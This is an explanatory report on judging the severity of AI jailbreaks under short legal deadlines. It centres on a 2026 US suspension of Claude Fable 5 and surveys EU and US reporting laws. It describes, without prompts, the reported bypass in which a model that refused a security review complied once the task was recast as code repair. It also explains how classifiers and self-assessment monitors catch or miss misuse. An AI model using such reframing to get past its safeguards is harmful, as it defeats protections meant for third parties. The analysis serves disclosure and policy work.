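# Assessing the severity of AI model vulnerabilities under short regulatory deadlines

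## What a vulnerability in an AI model is and what its assessment must establish

An AI model vulnerability is a repeatable way to make a deployed model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving working help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Researchers, customers, rival companies and government testers find and report vulnerabilities, and the developer must then decide whether each report is true and how much it matters. AI developers have little practice at this, unlike software companies, which have been doing it for decades. In June 2026 a US export-control order over one reported bypass led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model from all users for nearly three weeks, while the company and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

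### How developers guard a deployed model

A large language model learns dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge, and developers use several safeguards to keep the public from accessing the dangerous knowledge. They train the model itself to decline certain requests. They also use safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they score as dangerous. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

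Access controls determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Monitoring comes last, after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study bypasses. It also has the model assess each conversation right after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The results were judged against a stronger classifier, so the figures measure agreement with another AI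 system rather than accuracy. Monitoring can only help the developer close an account or build a better classifier, since the user already has the answer.

Anthropic calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it says it does not expect any developer's model to resist attacks perfectly. It aims to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Anyone assessing a vulnerability report therefore has to determine which safeguards the reporter got past. A prompt that gets past a classifier may still trigger a trained refusal, and an attack that needs hundreds of attempts may get the account closed before it succeeds.

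### Jailbreaks, and other flaws that resemble them

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Typically the user wraps a prohibited request in text that leads the model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow one unblocks one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an early example of a universal jailbreak, a passage of text from ChatGPT's first months that users could add to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content.

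People define "universal" differently. CNAS uses the word for a technique that may work even across unrelated subjects, while Anthropic, writing about Fable 5, uses it for one that opens up a wide range of cyber capabilities. Two parties can therefore agree on every fact about a technique and still disagree on whether it is universal.

Such techniques are not rare. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models and their safeguards, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four models and found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to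 help with cyberattacks. A test that finds no jailbreak shows only that its own methods didn't find one, so a new report can be true even if an earlier test was thorough.

The teams that receive vulnerability reports also receive reports of several other problems that need different handling. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them while working for the user. The user is harmed, and the instruction may look innocent ("forward this file"), so a classifier trained to detect weapons or malware may not flag it.

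Data leakage occurs when a model or the product around it reveals private information, such as another customer's conversation. Not every disclosure counts. For example, Anthropic's jailbreak work excludes techniques that extract its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and Anthropic publishes those instructions anyway.

The surrounding software can also have ordinary bugs, such as a faulty login check that lets one customer into another's account. These bugs don't depend on what the model has learned, and an engineer can fix them as in any other web service.

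How a developer classifies a vulnerability report can determine whether anyone acts on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the vulnerability programmes of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, where they exist, exclude jailbreaks and concentrate on traditional flaws such as stolen company data or broken authentication. The industry's own information-sharing agreement covers more, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) among the vulnerabilities that member companies may tell each other about.

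### The safety margin

A classifier can let a dangerous request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Since a developer cannot eliminate both kinds of mistake, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The harmless requests blocked out of caution are the safety margin.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

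| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until access controls can pick out trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as safety margin |
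| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; a block is almost always a false positive |

A bypass that reaches only the margin gives the user something the developer would have allowed if its classifier were more precise. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It calls a technique that reaches one specific harmful behaviour a narrow harmful jailbreak, and usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the narrowness limits the attacker. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which open an entire class of harmful behaviour. A reporter who has found any of these can truthfully claim to have got past the safeguards, so an assessor can learn little from that claim alone.

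Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. The distinction is sound, but it also gives the developer a convenient defence, because the developer decides where the margin ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies have a reputational interest in understating severity. Outsiders can check a claim that a jailbreak reached only the margin if the developer published the boundary before the report arrived. Anthropic published the detailed categories in the table after restoring access to Fable 5.

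A safety margin also blocks some harmless requests, and developers adjust its size. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, and the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Outside evaluators have also started to take the blocking of harmless requests into account. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reading safety scores next to capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

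### Where the comparison with software bugs breaks down

**A model's behaviour is probabilistic.** A classic software bug usually produces the same failure under the same conditions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different results on different attempts. Test results are therefore given as rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

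An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can become likely to succeed when repeated. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance passes 50% after about 50 attempts when *p* is 1.4%, and after about 12 when *p* is 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a developer who notices them can close the account. Still, the formula shows why neither one failed attempt to repeat a reported result nor one striking screenshot proves much.

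**A vulnerability in an AI model can seldom be fixed by repairing a single faulty line.** A programmer who finds a software flaw can often locate the code that causes it, change it and test the change, but a model's tendency to refuse isn't located in one place. As CNAS explains, machine learning uses training examples to approximate the boundary between refusing and answering, and no approximation is right everywhere. More examples make the approximation more accurate but do not remove every error. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

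People disagree about how much harder jailbreaks are to fix. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and cites this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair partly supports both views. Within just three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, and its success rate against one technique doesn't show whether it blocks related ones.

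**The same model output can count as a failure or as intended behaviour.** A program that lets a stranger read a bank customer's records has clearly failed, but people argue about whether a model has failed. An exploit written for an authorised security test can be identical to one written for a criminal break-in. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the text alone doesn't show.

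The verdict also depends on when the assessment is made. Under Anthropic's categories, finding a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models cannot find it and low-risk if they can, so a competitor's release can move an answer from high-risk to low-risk. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been a serious matter, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Policy changes can have the same effect. A trick that got Fable 5 to interpret a lab result would have been a bypass in June 2026, but after the August update many such questions needed no trick.

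A reporter and a developer can therefore look at the same transcript and disagree. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### The questions an assessment must answer

CNAS proposes a standing US government process that would receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test it on other companies' models before judging the risk. Anthropic's draft criteria address many of the same points from the developer's side. Together they yield six questions, and the order matters because answering "no" or "nothing" to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

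1. **Is it real?** Somebody other than the reporter has to obtain the same result from the deployed product, and to confirm that the answer is correct and that the safeguards should have stopped it. This takes the actual prompts. On the day of the suspension Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", which nobody can run.
2. **How often does it work?** Reproducibility means whether someone other than the reporter gets the same result, and how often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a bypass yields the prohibited result.
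3. **What does it add to an attacker's means?** This is the capability gain, or uplift: what the bypass provides beyond the tools and models already available. Unreliable output lowers it, since an attacker who needs expert judgment to pick the good answers from the bad has gained less. If the gain is zero, Anthropic's draft scale stops there and files the report as information only.
4. **How widely does it apply?** A technique may work for one request, for a whole subject or for several. CNAS also distinguishes a bypass that yields a single answer from one that survives a long conversation, or that holds while the model works on its own through many steps. And it may work on other developers' models, who then need to hear of it.
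5. **Who else has it?** The answer can range from one specialist team that keeps quiet to anybody who can copy a prompt from a public website.
6. **What can be done now?** The developer can block the one technique, restrict the model to users with a verified identity, or withdraw it. A reversible step of this kind, taken before the assessment is complete, is an interim measure.

### Severity, likelihood and urgency

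Severity is how much harm a vulnerability makes possible. Likelihood is the chance that somebody will use it to do that harm. Urgency is how soon the developer or a government has to act. It depends on severity, likelihood, and whether there is a useful step to take.

If a government institute spends months on a universal jailbreak and tells only the developer, the vulnerability is severe, but hardly anyone else could use it. The developer may therefore have time for a careful repair. Many people will use a public trick that reaches only the safety margin, but it will do very little harm. The case for acting within hours is strongest when a severe bypass is already circulating.

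Software security has separate instruments for these judgments. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance of exploitation, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is used to decide how soon to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from all three. The AI proposals combine these judgments more. Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), adds points for severity (capability gain and breadth) to points for likelihood (how easily an attacker can obtain and use the technique). A single number is easy to pass on to a minister or a board, but two reports can receive the same level for different reasons, and the person with the deadline needs to know those reasons.

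Anthropic has promised to start on preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Under that rule, a bypass may keep working while its severity is being assessed. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government acted before the parties had settled how severe a bypass was.

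## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, hour by hour

Claude Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon first told US officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Reporters reconstructed most of that day from anonymous sources on one side or the other, and the two sides disagree about what happened in some of the most important hours.

### Before the Amazon report

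Some officials distrusted Anthropic well before it released Fable 5. In April 2026 the company gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened export controls over Mythos access around the start of June, though a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a telecom customer without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable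 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. That framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Administration officials nevertheless accuse the company of failing to "honor" the order. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

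### From release to shutdown

All times are US Eastern.

- **Tuesday 9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to the timeline that Anthropic later published.
- **Wednesday 10 June.** A hacker makes the public jailbreak claim that Anthropic disputed. Anthropic and the reporters who covered the shutdown trace it to Amazon's findings instead.
- **Thursday 11 June.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They send Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two speak the same day. Herrera and Nolan have this from two sources familiar with Amazon, and add that Amazon had already notified Anthropic.
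- **Thursday evening to Friday morning.** Amazon calls officials to share its report, and at least five other companies call too, according to Axios.
- **Friday 12 June, early.** Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios.
- **1 pm.** The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", an Anthropic source told Axios.
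- **5:21 pm.** The written directive arrives, by the account of Anthropic. Axios puts it at about 5:30.
- **About 10 pm.** Users lose access to Fable 5, according to Axios.
- **Friday 26 June.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter seen by Axios for *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **Tuesday 30 June.** Lutnick announces the end of the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.
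- **Wednesday 1 July.** Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5.

Accounts of what happened on Friday morning differ. The official describes hours of persuasion, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Both can be true if officials discussed the jailbreak all morning without calling it a national security threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute window after the written order. But The Decoder was summarising other outlets, including Axios, whose source puts the call at 1 pm. By that account, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the written order arrived.

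Officials say they asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Only withdrawal was realistic within 90 minutes, since the fix took more than two weeks.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, but it did not explicitly order a worldwide shutdown. The requirement applied inside the United States too, because US export rules count giving a foreign national access there as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order covered some of its own employees. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back that night when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

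### Who held what evidence

Amazon had the most information, since its researchers had run the tests and written them up. It has said very little about them in public. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). It is unclear who started the work. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

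The government received Amazon's report on Thursday evening, less than 24 hours before the letter. It is still unknown whether anyone in government reproduced the bypass in that time. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, but gave no date. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Kessler's answer leaves unclear whether CAISI had tested the reported bypass by 12 June or had evaluated the model's capabilities more generally.

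The calls from other companies are hard to assess. CNAS writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", while Axios reports only that the companies called. The calls would have been strong corroboration if they described five independent bypasses, but almost no evidence if five executives were only passing on Amazon's alarm.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, also reported a claim about China that would have made the matter much more urgent if true. Other outlets relay it in two versions. Nolan reports that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the government suspected such a group had accessed Mythos, which would not necessarily have involved the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis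 for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic complained that the government gave it only verbal evidence. By Friday evening, however, the company had also reviewed a demonstration and a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and had checked the findings against other models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Lutnick did name a legal ground, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That ground identified the users the government was worried about, but not which behaviour Anthropic should block.

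In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models have the same capability. They also asked when officials first contacted the developer and whether those officials gave it a chance to fix the problem. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

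### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-coordination company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She describes the researchers' test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output by hand into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the Amazon report discussed no new flaws in real code.

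Moussouris concludes that this "is not a guardrail bypass". That goes too far, because the model first refused a task and then did much of it under another description. Her argument about severity is better. Nobody can repair a flaw without finding it, so a safeguard that reliably stops the model from finding flaws also stops it from repairing them. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that attackers can also benefit from the repairs, since they reveal where the flaws are.

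She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's repair proved the first prediction wrong, but the second was correct because the new classifier interferes with ordinary debugging.

Anthropic's description of the report changed over time. On 12 June the company wrote of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's tests found that much weaker models could write the same demonstration, which supports its view of the severity. But its first statement left out the working exploit code, which was the part most likely to alarm an official.

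Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. Their signatures are weak evidence about the Amazon report, though, since Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

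### The officials' case

The government's argument starts from Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept such a model from the public. On 13 June, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around those safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

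Amazon was also a credible source by ordinary standards. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered. Officials with a day to decide could reasonably give weight to a warning that ran against the sender's financial interest. They could also reason that a successful attack on a bank, unlike a mistaken suspension, can't be undone.

Officials say Anthropic left them little choice. According to Sacks, Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". Another source said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

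This case depends on Sacks's assumption that the bypass opened up the capabilities that made Mythos special. The public evidence, including Moussouris's and Anthropic's descriptions of the report, doesn't show that it did. If Anthropic replied dismissively, that would give officials a reason to doubt that the company would act on a severe bypass, but it wouldn't make this one more severe.

### Anthropic's case

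Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave an attacker nothing unique to Mythos. More broadly, it argued that if the government recalled a model over every narrow bypass, new releases would halt across the industry. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

Lawyers had doubts about the process too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, its export-control bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. A customer with employees in Canada sued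 to overturn the order. Kessler later confirmed that the letter had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required. No other department therefore had to check the technical basis before the order took effect.

Anthropic's technical claims have held up fairly well since, but on 12 June officials had no neutral party to confirm them.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse two days later. They also cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer has such safeguards, so if officials did demand them, the government must have later settled for less.

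Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the approved list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they had approved every organisation on the list and could not approve every member of the public.

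The fix for Fable 5 itself had to pass review. A US official told Axios that Anthropic first presented the problem as already solved, with only fine-tuning left, but that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" but did not say which change had led to the decision.

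### GPT-5.6 Sol, two weeks later

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the "identical playbook" on "an even faster clock". The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, compared with 19 for Fable 5. The two cases also differ a good deal in other respects.

OpenAI had shown GPT‑5.6 Sol to the government before launch. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI calls the arrangement voluntary, but the company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. The White House cleared a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next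 day.

On launch day OpenAI also disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks. According to *Policy Pulse*, some of them kept working during long autonomous tasks, and the testers often needed only hours to develop them. Penligent, a security company, adds that UK AISI found such jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, and that the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning more insight into the system than an ordinary user gets. An outside attacker would probably need longer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had itself used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks.

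| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Status when the government stepped in | Public for three days | Not yet released |
| What came first | Amazon's report of a bypass | OpenAI's own briefing of officials |
| Form of the restriction | Export-control order | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| Bypass at issue | One technique, narrow by Anthropic's account | Several universal jailbreaks |
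| Effect on the public | Lost a model already in use | Waited 13 days for a new one |

On the published facts, Sol's jailbreaks were more severe than the Amazon technique, yet Sol stayed online. UK AISI had also jailbroken Fable 5 before its launch, and officials did not stop the release over it. Citing Anthropic's documentation, CNAS reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days.

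Capability might explain the different treatment. In June an administration official told Axios that rival models were not at Mythos's level, and that any model that was would have to go through the administration first. But OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing, so the gap had become small. Sol had gone through the administration, but Anthropic believed Fable 5 had too. It is unclear whether US officials knew of UK AISI's findings when they cleared Sol.

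## Which laws set deadlines, and what starts the clock

No statute set the 90-minute deadline that US officials gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Several laws do give companies a fixed time, sometimes only a few hours, to report security problems to an authority. Almost all of these laws apply only after someone has exploited a flaw or suffered harm, so a developer that learns of a working jailbreak nobody has misused usually faces no legal deadline.

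The table shows the main rules as of December 2026. Where EU law gives a maximum fine as both a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover, the higher one applies.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
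| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
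| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential and important services | Significant incident | 24 hours | Set nationally; for essential services the ceiling must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major | Set nationally |
| India's 2022 cybersecurity directions | Companies, service providers and public bodies | Listed cyber incidents | 6 hours | A year in prison, a fine or both |

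### Staged reporting in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for products sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of its other requirements, and they also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability must report it in three stages, which Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) sets out in full:

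1. **Within 24 hours**, an early warning that names, where applicable, the member states where the manufacturer knows the product is available.
2. **Within 72 hours of becoming aware**, general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, along with any steps that the manufacturer has taken or that users can take.
3. **Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available**, a final report on the vulnerability's severity and impact, the fix and, if known, the attacker.

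A severe incident has the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. An example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel.

The authorities therefore hear of the problem long before the manufacturer has to explain how severe it is. For an exploited vulnerability, Article 14 doesn't require a description of severity until the final report, and the deadline for that report depends on when a fix exists. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the early warning doesn't need a complete analysis. This makes a 24-hour deadline workable, but a regulator who has only the early warning knows very little about the danger.

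Manufacturers file reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. In exceptional circumstances the CSIRT can delay passing it on, because sharing details of an unfixed flaw widely is risky. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, registration takes a few minutes, and a company's representative can file up to 20 notifications before the CSIRT has verified the link to the company. A manufacturer new to the platform can therefore still meet the deadline.

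Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. This suits a flaw that users can patch, but a detailed notice about a jailbreak would mostly help people who wanted to copy it, and ordinary users couldn't fix the model.

Public figures on the platform's use may be slow to appear. ENISA must prepare a trend report every two years, the first by September 2028, but the CRA does not require it to publish the report. The platform will not accept voluntary reports, including those on vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, until a later version.

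### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover a hosted AI model?

The CRA applies to products, but many people use AI models as a service. The European Commission adopted guidance on the distinction in July 2026, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal that November (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). Under the guidance, software that runs remotely is generally outside the CRA (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). NIS2 and, for finance, DORA already cover such services (DLA Piper, 2026).

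A chatbot that people open only in a web browser is therefore probably not a product under the CRA. But AI companies also offer phone and desktop apps, and Addleshaw Goddard gives a downloaded phone app as an example of a covered product. The remote software behind an app counts as part of the product if it meets three conditions, which the German security company SCHUTZWERK lists in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). The software must process data at a distance, the app must need it to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have developed it or had it developed under its own responsibility.

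A developer's own chat app appears to meet all three, since the app can do little without the model. The CRA could then cover the model when someone uses it through the app but not when they use the same model through a browser. A company that builds an app on another developer's model did not develop the model itself, so it would probably have to treat it as an outside component and assess the risks.

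Even if the CRA covers the model, it may not cover a jailbreak. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to people who don't use the product. A jailbreak that helps criminals attack a hospital could fit that definition. However, the CRA's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) describe active exploitation as a security breach resulting from a flaw in the manufacturer's product, and give weaknesses in login checks as an example. If a jailbroken model writes malware, the criminals usually get into the hospital through a flaw in someone else's software.

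The narrower reading fits the examples better. It would still cover many prompt injections, because they make a product act against its user. The Commission has indicated that later guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act interact.

### When a company becomes aware

The CRA's deadlines run from awareness, which the Commission's guidance places between suspicion and full confirmation. They do not run from the first report because many reports turn out to be wrong, and authorities would receive too many false alarms if each one started a 24-hour clock. According to SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment establishes "with a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the flaw in its product. The manufacturer must begin that assessment without delay, but it does not need to know the cause or the full damage.

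The test comes from older law. Orrick notes that the guidance follows an implementing regulation under NIS2 and the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on reporting breaches of personal data. The data protection guidelines allow a company a short investigation after it first hears of a possible breach, whether from a customer, a distributor or a newspaper. The company does not count as aware while it is investigating.

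A slow investigation can therefore postpone the deadline, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that ENISA's platform does not record when the manufacturer became aware. The manufacturer has to prove the time from its own records. The platform's 72-hour countdown doesn't show it, because the countdown starts at the first filing, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what awareness means.

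Other regimes start the clock at different points. Under India's directions, an organisation must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it, which leaves much less time for an investigation. Under DORA, a financial firm must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit discourages firms from delaying classification, though a firm that first classifies an incident as major after that time still gets four hours.

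### The laws written for AI models

The EU AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights protections.

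The Act gives no number of days for these models. The numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance:

| What happened | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
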